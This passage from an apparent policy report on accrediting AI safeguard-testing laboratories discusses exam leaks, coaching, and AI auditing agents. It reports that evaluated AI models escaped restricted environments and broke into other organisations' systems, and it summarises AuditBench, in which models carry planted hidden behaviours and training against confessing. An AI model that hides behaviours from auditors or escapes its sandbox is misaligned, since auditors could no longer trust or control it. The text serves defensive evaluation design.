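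Tracking which certified models are later broken would, over several years, test all three assumptions together. If models passed by laboratories with good panel scores are broken as often as models passed by other laboratories, the panel is measuring the wrong thing.

### Leaks, coaching and AI attackers

Samples will leak as staff change jobs, and a laboratory that has found a working attack can use it again. Replacing the fictional facts is easy but doesn't help much if laboratories already know how the lock works, so the examiner has to keep inventing new locks. Retired samples could be published for practice. Publicly released models, such as those of Finke and colleagues, are already better suited to practice than to an exam.

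Laboratories will also train for the panel, which is useful unless they learn only to recognize the examiner's habits instead of how to attack safeguards. If an examiner always hides facts in the second half of a model's layers, the examination will soon test whether laboratories know to look there. Using several examiners who work separately would make such habits harder to exploit.

The examiners may know less than the people they examine, but this is a limited problem because hiding an ability is easier than finding it. In Taylor and colleagues' game, each side had only three or four people, and the side that prepared the models won. A laboratory that knows more than the examiner can also demonstrate it by beating the reference cost. However, the examiner can test only for attacks it has already thought of.

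AI agents may increasingly carry out the attacks, in which case the exam must cover the agent as well as the staff. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and had an AI agent try to identify the behavior in each. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly questioned the models and didn't fine-tune them. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%, while one meant to make the models more honest lowered it to 22.3%.

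Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own didn't help the agent, because it used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion. Testing a laboratory's tools separately therefore isn't enough. The results also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behavior. With the best tool, the agent identified up to 87% of behaviors that models had learned from documents describing them. The tool helped much less when models had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing.

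An accreditation body should test the same combination of agent, tools and staff that the laboratory uses for clients, and test it again when the laboratory changes any of them. Agents make tests easy to repeat. Sheshadri and colleagues ran theirs 16 times on each model with each set of tools, which no human team would do. However, repeated runs on one model provide evidence about that model only.

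The examiner also has to protect the answers from the agent. Finke and colleagues cite recent cases in which AI models under evaluation escaped their restricted environments and broke into other organizations' systems. The examiner should keep the passwords, test questions and reference attacks on computers the agent can't reach.

If most laboratories use the same agent, they will tend to miss the same attacks. The accreditation body should therefore record which agent each laboratory uses, and a certification body that wants a second opinion should choose a laboratory that uses a different agent.
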